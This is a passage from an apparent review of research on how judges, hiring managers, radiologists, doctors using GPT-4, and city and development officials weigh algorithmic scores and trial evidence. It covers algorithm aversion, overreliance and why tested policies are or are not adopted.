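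The trial's design may also partly explain the lack of effect in Dane County. The same judges handled cases with and without the score, so what they learned from the PSA in one case could influence their decision in the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the county's data to simulate judges who responded to the scores in different ways, and examined how much these responses could distort the measured effect.

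The researchers have since run a second randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, described in *Triage Score* (2026). They have all the information that judges had when making their decisions, including the police affidavits, which they analyse with the help of generative AI. They can therefore account for facts in the written story of an arrest that a table of ages and convictions leaves out, and that earlier studies could treat only as a judge's unknown private information. They use the data both to assess the PSA and to develop a replacement for it.

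### Managers who hire against the test

Companies can check overrides against a simpler outcome, how long a new employee stays. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs at 131 locations, starting at different times. After testing began, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers saw the results but could still hire an applicant with a low grade when one with a higher grade was available.

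Managers who made more of these exceptions, when choosing from similar pools of applicants, hired people who left sooner. If they had made the exceptions because they noticed hidden strengths, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and that the firms would do better to limit their discretion.

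Employers care about more than how long someone stays, and a manager may be right to prefer a fast worker for six months to a slow one for a year. The researchers looked at output per hour in the firms that recorded it and found no sign that managers were giving up longer employment for faster work, but they could not measure everything that makes someone good to work with. Their result also comes from jobs with high turnover, where a firm hires many people for the same work, so it provides little evidence about choosing a finance director.

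In *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, the psychologist Scott Highhouse argues that managers trust interviews because they believe that job performance can be predicted almost perfectly and that experience gives people the intuition to do it. The first belief makes a test with a known error rate look like a poor substitute. *Why don't they learn?*, a reply to his article, explains why both beliefs persist. Managers are slow to learn how their hires turned out, and they often learn nothing about the people they rejected. They probably assume that those rejections were right and so build up a long record of apparent successes.

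Bail judges have much the same problem. In the mid-Atlantic city, overrides that detained someone made up about 10% of all cases, and overrides that released someone made up about 9%. Judges would never learn whether they had been right to detain someone, which was the outcome of more than half of the overrides. When they released someone against the recommendation, they could learn of a mistake from the news.

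### What judges can say for themselves

Judges may have goals other than minimizing new arrests. The law allows them to consider blame as well as risk in sentencing, so a judge who is lenient to a 19-year-old with a high risk score may have correctly predicted what he would do. Court data can show that judges are consistently lenient to the young, but not whether this leniency is wrong. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are also reluctant to be harsh to young defendants in bail decisions, and that earlier studies therefore mistook some of judges' values for prediction errors.

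That defence is weaker for the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there required them to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. The researchers also checked whether the judges were pursuing other aims. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they looked separately at defendants of different ages, races and levels of education. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and reduce racial disparities at the same time. A judge could still have some aim that none of these checks captured.

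Private information is the easiest defence of overrides to test, because an override that uses good information should lead to better outcomes. About a tenth of the mid-Atlantic judges pass this test, and perhaps those in Dane County do too. The defence is also a good argument against making any score binding, because a ban on overrides would have stopped the best judges as well as the worst.

Judges also answer in public for a release that goes wrong, but hardly ever for a needless detention. Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed mentioned this. It may explain why Virginia's sex offenders received shorter sentences on average after the state introduced a score meant to lengthen some sentences. A low score could give a judge political cover for leniency that she already thought right. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*,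 found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. The extra adherence protected the judges but hardly changed the rate of trouble. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, also found that judges' use of pretrial scores depends on their concerns about legitimacy.

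Doubts about fairness are the hardest to settle with court data. Researchers can measure whether overrides widen racial gaps. In Virginia's most responsive courts, the gap grew partly because judges used their discretion more generously for white defendants. The better mid-Atlantic judges, by contrast, were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. But all these studies count new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as what a person does. If officers arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a score built from past arrests will overstate their risk, and later arrests will seem to confirm it. A judge who lowers her estimate for that reason could be right about crime and still look wrong in the data. Missed court dates are a better test because they depend less on the police, and the mid-Atlantic judges did no better on those.

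## Doctors working beside a more accurate AI model

Court records show how often judges override a score, but not what made them distrust it. Psychologists have studied this kind of distrust in the laboratory, where they can control what people see of an algorithm before asking them to decide whether to use it. In more recent experiments, researchers have given doctors AI models that were more accurate than most of those doctors.

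### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict business students' performance from facts in their applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to first see the results of 15 of the model's predictions, 15 of their own, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

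The model's predictions were off by 22 percentile points on average, and the participants' by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform them. The model's errors lowered their confidence in it, while their own larger errors barely affected their confidence in themselves. The pattern was similar when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions, and in a different task where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

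Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance to use a superior algorithm "algorithm aversion." Emergency doctors in Pittsburgh had reacted similarly after the chest pain instrument made an obvious error. The participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model, because an average error of 22 points is large and people who had never seen it perform may have expected better, but they were wrong to turn to something worse.

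A small amount of control makes people much more willing to use a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants knew a model's average error before choosing whether to use it. When they had to accept its predictions unchanged, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentile points. In a second experiment, 47% chose the fixed model and about 70% chose an adjustable one, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 points. Participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate predictions, because more of them relied on it.

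*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) replicated this finding with 280 people and a model that predicted bike rentals. About 51% chose to use the model when it was fixed, and 74% when it was adjustable.

People do not usually start out distrusting algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice, and could then revise their guesses. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, and those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. This is consistent with the 2015 experiments, in which people mostly preferred the model until they saw its errors. But an older study cited in *Algorithm appreciation* found that people still preferred an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, so the effect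 of errors may depend on the task.

Experts behaved differently from lay people when Logg's team gave the same forecasting questions to 301 people recruited online and 70 American national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or a person, which suggests that experts who ignore an algorithm may be resisting advice in general. With advice from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the lay group's. That accuracy result rests on only three events, one of which happened although the advice had put its chance at 12%.

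### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of various conditions. Radiologists saw the X-ray by itself, with an AI model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same patients' X-rays with all four sets of information, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare a radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI.

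The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and uses only the X-ray. To judge accuracy, the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to estimate the probability of each condition, and counted a condition as present if their average was above 50%. Experts can be wrong even when they agree, but the main results held under several other standards. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it would assign a higher probability to the patient with the condition 85% of the time. The best possible combination of the AI and a radiologist would have raised that to 88%.

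The AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's predicted probability of a condition was close to zero, and less accurate when it was intermediate. Giving them the patient's clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

To measure how radiologists used the predictions, Agarwal's team first had to estimate what each radiologist should have concluded. They trained another model to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's unaided opinion and the AI's prediction together. They then fitted this equation to the radiologists' answers:

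log(odds with AI) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(odds without AI)

The AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds of disease. Someone who combined this factor perfectly with their own opinion would give each a weight of 1. In the version that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI a weight (b) of 0.26 and their own opinion a weight (d) of 0.88. In two other versions, b was 0.25 and 0.53, still well below d.

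Underweighting cannot explain why the AI made some estimates worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer. The researchers found that radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence from their own readings, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have some condition, a radiologist thinks this patient has a 20% chance of it, and the AI predicts 50%. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine. If the AI's evidence were entirely new to her, she should raise her estimate to 69%. With the weights that Agarwal's team estimated, she raises it to 34%. But the AI's prediction may be based on the same faint shadow that she has already considered. If so, it adds nothing and she should stay at 20%, so 34% is too high even though she discounted the AI heavily.

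Consistent with this account, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas a correct calculation would have lowered them. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Most of the radiologists did not think poorly of the AI either. They had seen 50 examples of its output before starting, and only 16% called it inaccurate in a survey afterwards.

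### Doctors with GPT-4

Unlike CheXpert, a language model can discuss a case with a doctor and give reasons for its suggestions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 of the doctors were fully trained and 24 were residents, and each had an hour for up to six cases. Experts marked the answers without knowing which doctors had used GPT-4.

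*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports a trial in which the median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (interval 2 to 30).

GPT-4 might not beat doctors by 16 points in a clinic, because the cases were written summaries, and somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to record. The marking scheme also gave credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which may favour a model that writes at length over a doctor with ten minutes per case. But neither objection explains why the doctors with GPT-4 gained so little from it, since they faced the same marking scheme and could have used its answers.

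Goh's team suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations. The first explanation led to a 2025 trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, which used a custom version of GPT-4 with instructions designed to support collaboration with clinicians. Such a redesign can help a doctor who does not know what to ask, but she still has to decide whether to believe an answer that contradicts her own.

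Doctors did benefit from GPT-4 in a different task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a randomised trial in which 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patient cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher. One possible reason is that a doctor can add a good suggestion to a treatment plan without giving up anything she already believes, whereas accepting a new diagnosis usually means admitting that her first one was wrong. Both trials used a model from 2023. Later models are more capable, so doctors lose more by ignoring good advice, but this does not by itself make doctors better at recognising it.

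### Experts using AI in their everyday work

Doctors in an experiment have to look at the AI's output, but at work they can stop using it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study of radiologists who had AI tools in three hospital departments. In two of the departments, the radiologists found reconciling the AI's results with their own so tiring that they stopped considering the AI's results.

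A large experiment in college admissions suggests that a score may have little effect on experts even when it stays in front of them. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The models scored 73% of applicants differently, by an average of about two points.

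Among those applicants, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. Chance could easily explain the gap of 0.42 percentage points. However, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and an increase of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

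Even if the scores had little effect, the officers were not necessarily wrong. They could read recommendation letters that the models never received, and the difference between two equally good models' scores is partly noise. Admissions also has no agreed right answer, so Lee and colleagues could not test whether the officers' choices were better than the models'. By contrast, a radiologist who disregards a correct warning of disease has made an error.

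### When doctors follow wrong advice

Doctors can also trust an AI too much, which researchers call overreliance. They call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output despite having information that should have revealed the error. Overreliance undermines the main argument for keeping a doctor in charge, which is that she will catch the AI's mistakes.

Wolczynski and colleagues describe a study in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to accept incorrect advice. A hospital that tells all its staff to trust the AI more could therefore help the experienced radiologists but harm the novices.

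People supervising an algorithm do not reliably catch its worst errors either. Lee's team cite an experiment in which people were less likely to intervene when the algorithm's recommendations were least accurate. The child-abuse hotline workers who resisted faulty risk scores could check the scores against case files, but a doctor looking at the same X-ray as the AI may have nothing comparable. If she mistakes a harmless shadow for disease and the AI makes the same error, its agreement will make her more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

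The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment often moved towards the AI when they should not have. Without the AI, their estimates differed from the specialists' verdicts by roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used their model to sort cases by how radiologists who treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence would move. Seeing the prediction increased the average error by 0.042 in cases where they would move in the wrong direction, and by 0.032 where they would move in the right direction but possibly too far. It reduced the error by 0.095 where they would move in the right direction and not too far. The average result was therefore flat because radiologists failed to use some good advice and tended to follow misleading advice.

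Counting how often doctors follow an AI is not enough to tell these failures apart. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, and the AI is right in 70 of them. The table compares four ways the doctor might respond.

| What the doctor does | Times she follows the AI | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own diagnosis | 0 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
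| Always follows the AI | 100 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Follows it 70 times, at random | 70 | 21 | 21 | 58 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last two doctors follow the AI equally often, but one makes 42 mistakes and the other makes none. The doctor who makes 42 mistakes follows the AI at random, so she rejects too much good advice and accepts too much bad advice. An auditor who knew only that she followed the AI 70% of the time could not tell whether she should trust it more or less. The auditor would also need to know which advice was right.

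Doctors rarely have that information when they decide, and Wolczynski's team note that they often don't learn the outcome of a diagnosis later either. Even when they do learn it, a wrong diagnosis does not prove that they trusted the AI too much. If an AI gives a 70% chance of pneumonia, and 70% of such patients have it, a doctor who treats all of them will be wrong in three cases out of ten. Those three are not evidence of overreliance unless she had information that could have distinguished them from the other seven.

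A hospital can avoid part of this problem without knowing who is right about today's patient, because it can learn from past cases how accurate the AI is at each level of confidence. Agarwal's team calculated that the best system would give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Few would go to a radiologist assisted by the AI, unless radiologists learned to combine its predictions with their own judgment better. This resembles Grove and Meehl's advice to let one method prevail, except that the choice of method depends on the case.

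An AI that sometimes withholds advice could also change how people respond to the advice it gives. In Wolczynski's experiment, lay participants made financial decisions with an AI that either advised them every time or withheld its advice on some decisions chosen at random. The advice was always sound. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of it when the AI sometimes withheld advice, while people who did not tended to accept less. When the AI advised every time, those who considered themselves knowledgeable became less receptive over time, although they had seen no errors. The experiment involved no medical decisions, so it is only weak evidence about what doctors would do.

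### Four explanations for ignoring good advice

Fear of lawsuits could make a radiologist reluctant to rule out a disease. She might then raise her estimate when the AI's prediction is higher than hers, but refuse to lower it when the prediction is lower. Agarwal's team tested this and rejected it, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. However, the radiologists knew they were reading old cases, so nobody could sue them over a mistake. The experiment shows that doctors underweight AI even without legal risk, but legal risk may still affect how they use it in hospitals.

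The direction of any such effect depends on the AI's accuracy. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, presents a theoretical model of a doctor who can quickly confirm an AI's diagnosis or work out her own more slowly. She uses the AI if

effort saved ≥ her share of the loss × cost of an error × (her accuracy − the AI's accuracy)

Xiao values the effort saved by using the AI at 60 and the loss from an error at 2,000, and assumes that the doctor is right 95% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The doctor then stops using the AI if she has to bear more than 60% of the loss. But if the AI is more accurate than she is, using it reduces her expected loss from errors, so greater liability gives her more reason to use it. Liability would then discourage her from using it only if she expected a court to punish an error made with the AI more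 severely than the same error made without it. Some doctors may expect this, but the model contains no data on the question.

Doctors may also worry that others will think less of them for using AI. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person. This gives doctors a reason to hide their use of AI or avoid it. However, this worry cannot explain the radiology results, because those radiologists worked remotely, without patients or colleagues present.

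A third explanation is that doctors reject advice when they cannot see the reasons for it. In Bohlen's experiment, half of the participants saw charts showing how the model used each fact, such as temperature or time of day. About 64% of them chose the model, compared with 60% of the rest. The sample was too small to rule out a benefit of more than 10 percentage points, and general charts may be less persuasive than reasons for a particular prediction. The GPT-4 diagnosis trial is further evidence against this explanation, because doctors in that trial could ask for reasons as often as they liked and still gained little.

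There is somewhat better evidence that people use AI badly because they do not know how often they themselves are wrong. Agarwal's team cite later research in which how well radiologists judged their own accuracy reliably predicted how much they gained from AI, while their experience and unaided accuracy did not. Laboratory results also support this explanation. In one of the 2015 experiments, some participants earned a bonus for any prediction within 20 percentile points of the truth, an easy target. They were more confident in their own predictions than people with stricter targets and less likely to choose the model, although they thought no worse of it.

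This explanation also fits the professions in which experts resist most, because a doctor who seldom learns how her diagnoses turned out has no record to compare with the AI's. But most of the evidence for it is correlational, and it covers only part of the problem. A radiologist who knew her own error rate exactly could still count the same shadow twice, once in her own reading and again in the AI's. To avoid that, she would need to know how often she and the AI make the same mistakes, which she cannot learn from her own cases alone.

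### Adoption in late 2026

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. A model from 2019 did outperform most of the radiologists on the task in Agarwal's experiment. Yet the August 2026 version of that study still describes approved AI tools as assistants that do not usually operate on their own. According to the study, 119 AI products for radiology were on the market in 2020, 46 of them approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. About 60% of the radiologists in the experiment had already worked with AI, but they are not a representative sample, and radiologists who have worked with a tool do not necessarily rely on it, as the two departments that gave up on theirs show.

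*Augmentation or erosion?* finds that randomised evidence on language models in complex diagnosis is still scarce and less favourable than for other uses. A hospital that wants to know whether such a model would improve its doctors' diagnoses therefore has little evidence except trials with written cases. Regulators and hospitals have mostly chosen to let AI assist while a doctor makes the final decision. This protects patients from some of the AI's errors and leaves someone accountable, but in the radiology experiment it was seldom the most accurate arrangement.

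## City and development officials shown trial results

Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities tested changes to their letters and emails on their own residents. Their officials could not object, as many of the experts in the earlier cases could, that the evidence came from somewhere else, such as another hospital or court. The cities still adopted only about a quarter of the changes they had tested.

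### Seventy-three trials in 30 cities

The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that uses findings from psychology to improve public services through small changes such as clearer wording. In one trial, a city sent its usual letter about unpaid traffic fines to some people and a simpler letter to others, then counted who paid within three months. Across the trials, the changes raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

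The conditions favoured adoption. City staff helped design each change, the city's lawyers and communications teams could object before the trial began, and the unit tried to test only changes the city could keep using. After the trial, the unit gave city leaders a presentation and a short report in plain language.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, contacted every department involved and found out whether it had used the tested version after the trial. Cities had adopted 20 of the 73 changes, or 27%. The trial results made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 25% of the changes that did not improve the outcome, 25% of those with gains small enough to be due to chance, and 30% of those with statistically significant gains.

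Adoption depended far more on whether the city already sent the letter or message before the trial. Cities kept 14 of the 21 changes to existing communications (67%) but only 6 of the 52 communications created for a trial (12%). These counts are inferred from the percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues report.

| | Adopted after a significant gain | Adopted after any other result |
|---|---|---|
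| Existing communication | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| New communication | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

Officials with an existing letter kept nearly every change that clearly worked and about half of the others, while those with a new letter kept almost nothing, regardless of how well it had worked.

With only 73 trials, some of these patterns are uncertain. The difference between 9 of 10 and 5 of 11 could be due to chance, and so could the rise in adoption from 17% among the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% among the third with the largest. The sample is also too small to rule out a 20-percentage-point difference in adoption between trials with statistically significant results and the others. The gap between existing and new communications is much more certain. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate it at 53 percentage points after adjusting for the type of nudge, with a 95% interval from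 about 28 to 78.

Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 people, most of them academics or nudge unit staff, to predict the results, and hardly anyone expected a gap this large. Their average forecast for overall adoption, 32%, was close to the actual rate. But they expected existing communications to have an advantage of only 11 points, and even the government workers among them expected only 22.

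### Inertia or cost

DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. A city first has to decide whether to send anything, and then what the letter should say. If the city already sends a letter, it has made the first decision and has staff and a routine for sending it, so changing the words takes little effort. A letter created for a trial has no such routine, so it stops unless somebody arranges to send it again. Consistent with this explanation, cities that did not adopt a new communication sent nothing afterwards, rather than a different version.

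The gap was nearly the same for emails and text messages as for letters and postcards, so the cost of materials does not explain it. It also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, so it was not only a difference between well-run and badly run cities. Officials had not simply forgotten the results, since staff were right in 14 of the 15 cases in which they said years later that they remembered what a trial had found.

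This evidence is stronger against postage as an explanation than against staff time, which the researchers count as a possible cause of inertia. The two kinds of trial also differed in policy area. Fines and debts accounted for 43% of trials with existing letters and 17% of those with new ones, and a city has to pursue its debts every year regardless of a trial's results. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for policy area, but the comparison within cities includes only the ten that had run both kinds of trial.

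The researchers also surveyed city staff about 25 trials with promising results that had not led to adoption, and they surveyed 45 officials from other cities. Both groups said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence and reminders lowest. Reminders can help a doctor who forgets a step during treatment, but the problem for these officials seems to have been a lack of time or permission. One respondent wrote that if evaluation is not part of what an employee's manager expects, "it falls off their priority list".

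If cities had adopted every version with a positive effect, they would have improved the outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points, three times the 0.89 points they achieved. This somewhat exaggerates the loss, because it uses the best result from each trial, and the best of several results is usually partly due to luck. Still, cities dropped two new communications that had raised the outcome by more than 20 points, and inertia isn't a good reason to give up gains of that size.

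Counting letters may also miss some of the trials' influence. In 22% of cases, officials said that a trial had led them to use a similar message elsewhere or to run more trials. They reported this more often after significant results. The researchers could not check these accounts as they had checked the letters, but the accounts suggest that a good result can influence a department that does not keep the letter.

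### How officials revise a belief

Inertia should matter less when officials only have to say what they believe. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how 400 people changed their minds when they saw new results. They recruited participants at the headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and at workshops where government officials and researchers spend a week designing evaluations together. About 21% were policymakers, 40% worked for development banks or aid agencies, and 39% were researchers. People who attend such workshops are probably more interested in evidence than most officials.

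In the main task, participants considered imaginary programmes, such as one that pays families if their children go to school, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled. Each participant used sliders to divide 100% probability among possible effects on enrolment. A participant might put 50% on a rise of two percentage points and 25% each on one and three. The sliders recorded both her best guess and how certain she was. She then saw results from two imaginary studies. The researchers randomly included a result two points above or below her own estimate, and randomly showed narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Afterwards she set the sliders again.

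Vivalt and Coville compared her answers with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far a new result should change a belief. If her uncertainty and the study's error both follow a bell curve, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a vague belief or an imprecise study has a large variance. Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a gain of 5 points.

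- If the study is precise, with a standard error of 0.5 and a 95% interval from about 4 to 6, k is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. She should raise her estimate to 4.6.
- If the study is imprecise, with a standard error of 2 and an interval from about 1 to 9, k is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. She should raise her estimate only to 3.4.

An official who ignores the intervals might move her estimate halfway in both cases, to 4, which is too little for the precise study and too much for the imprecise one.

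Participants responded more to good news. The odds that they moved more than halfway towards the new results were about twice as high when the results were better than they had expected. The evidence that they neglected precision is weaker. They adjusted too little for the width of the intervals in one of the three main analyses, but in the other two the effect could be due to chance. The data were also noisy, with only 55% of the values of k falling between 0 and 1, where almost all of them should be. When the researchers used only those answers, the good-news effect could also be due to chance.

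The researchers among the participants did not clearly do better than the policymakers. They also gave precision too little weight. Their estimated good-news bias was equivalent to misreading a result as 0.18 points higher than it was, compared with 0.52 for policymakers, but both the researchers' figure and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Before seeing any results, policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

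Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies, someone with both biases would expect a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 under Bayes' rule. Her 95% range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The extra certainty could do more harm than the modest extra optimism. Small pilot projects often report large, uncertain gains, and larger, better studies tend to come later. An official who became too certain after the pilots would learn little from those later studies.

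Participants paid attention to uncertainty when real money was at stake. The researchers asked 308 of them to divide a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and carried out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave that option 8.4 percentage points less of the fund and gave research 5.7 points more. This response was sensible, though smaller than Bayes' rule would imply.

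Part of the problem may be that confidence intervals are hard to read. In a separate experiment, Vivalt and Coville asked members of the public recruited online to bid tokens for information of varying precision. By Bayes' rule, the most precise result was worth about 40 tokens and the least precise about 5. Participants bid 22 and 17 for these when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that carried the same information.

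### Brazilian mayors who paid for results

The strongest evidence that research can change what officials do comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) gave 764 municipal officials, nearly half of them mayors, 100 lottery tickets each for a trip to the United States. The officials could exchange tickets for the results of studies of early childhood programmes. They offered an average of 45 tickets per study, worth about $36 by the researchers' estimate, and 99% offered something.

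The officials also changed their minds. After seeing the first study, they gave roughly 60% of the weight in their new estimates to their earlier beliefs and nearly 40% to the study. They did not offer more for results from Colombia and Jamaica than for results from the United States, or give them more weight, even though Brazil is closer in income to Colombia and Jamaica. So these officials did not reject evidence for coming from places unlike their own towns, and they may even have been too willing to generalise.

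Like Vivalt and Coville's participants, the officials gave precision too little weight. The Colombian study had a sample of 1,420 and the Jamaican one 130. Under simplifying assumptions, the Colombian result should have counted about 11 times as much as the Jamaican one, relative to the official's earlier belief, but it counted less than twice as much.

Hjort's team found no sign that officials responded more to good news. The disagreement with Vivalt and Coville remains unresolved, though, because the larger studies happened to report smaller effects. If officials gave the bad news more weight because it came from larger studies, that extra weight could have hidden a preference for good news. The team also examined large and small studies separately, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a bias as large as the one Vivalt and Coville reported.

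A second experiment tested whether showing mayors research changed what their municipalities did. Researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited attended. One to two years later, 32% of municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending reminders, and attending had increased the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Since most invited mayors did not attend, 100 invitations led to about four more municipalities sending reminders.

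The session was short and the policy cheap, so the result is worthwhile. But it does not prove that the evidence itself persuaded the mayors, who also received a template for the letter and a reason to think about unpaid taxes. A recommendation without research behind it might have worked as well. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs that the session affected the wording of letters more in places that already sent letters, as their account of inertia predicts. However, another model fitted the data about equally well.

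### Presentation and training

Officials may also fail to use evidence because the arithmetic is hard. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) described imaginary programmes to American federal employees and asked for the highest cost at which they would support each one. There were 192 employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they changed the final outcome or only a step towards it.

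The researchers combined these facts into a single measure of impact and calculated the elasticity of the officials' valuations, which is roughly the percentage change in valuation for each 1% change in impact. It was 0.33, so doubling a programme's impact raised the officials' valuation of it by only about 26%. The elasticity among the general public was 0.21, which means an increase of about 16% when impact doubled.

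Two simple aids made officials' valuations of programmes more responsive to impact. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity to 0.59, so doubling a programme's impact increased the value officials gave it by about 51%. A calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected raised the elasticity to 0.53, so doubling the impact increased the value by about 44%.

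An elasticity of 1 is not necessarily correct, because an official can reasonably value things besides total impact, such as who benefits. But the calculator only did sums that officials could have done themselves, so it should not have changed their answers if those answers already fully reflected their values. Toma and Bell therefore have good evidence that the difficulty of the calculation was part of the problem, though the experiment did not require anyone to fund anything.

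Training may also help. Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, studied Pakistan's deputy ministers, who are senior civil servants chosen by competitive examination. According to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, the researchers randomly gave them either a book on telling causes from correlations or a self-help book. The officials then had to summarise their book and say how they would use it.

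In an earlier summary, Mehmood (2022) reported that the trained officials scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national exams on research methods and public policy, enough to move an average candidate ahead of roughly 70% to 80% of the others. The officials also said they valued quantitative evidence more, and the commissioning of randomised trials rose by 300%. The exam results are better evidence of learning than the stated opinions, since officials can guess what their trainers want to hear. The rise in trials is the most relevant result for practice, although the number of trials could still be small if officials had commissioned very few before.

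### Political commitments and local constraints

Better arithmetic will not help officials who interpret evidence to fit what they already want to believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) cites two studies of this among politicians. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) found that Danish politicians tended to misread evidence that conflicted with their political attitudes, and that giving them more evidence increased the influence of those attitudes. Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan (2024) found that politicians resisted attempts to correct this bias more than the general public did.

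The Brazilian officials showed no such tendency. If anything, they gave less weight to results that pushed them further in the direction they already leaned. The topics may explain the difference. A mayor who overestimates the benefits of a preschool programme can correct her forecast without giving up a position she has defended to voters. Neither the childhood programmes nor the tax letters seem to have divided the parties as, for example, private provision of public services often does.

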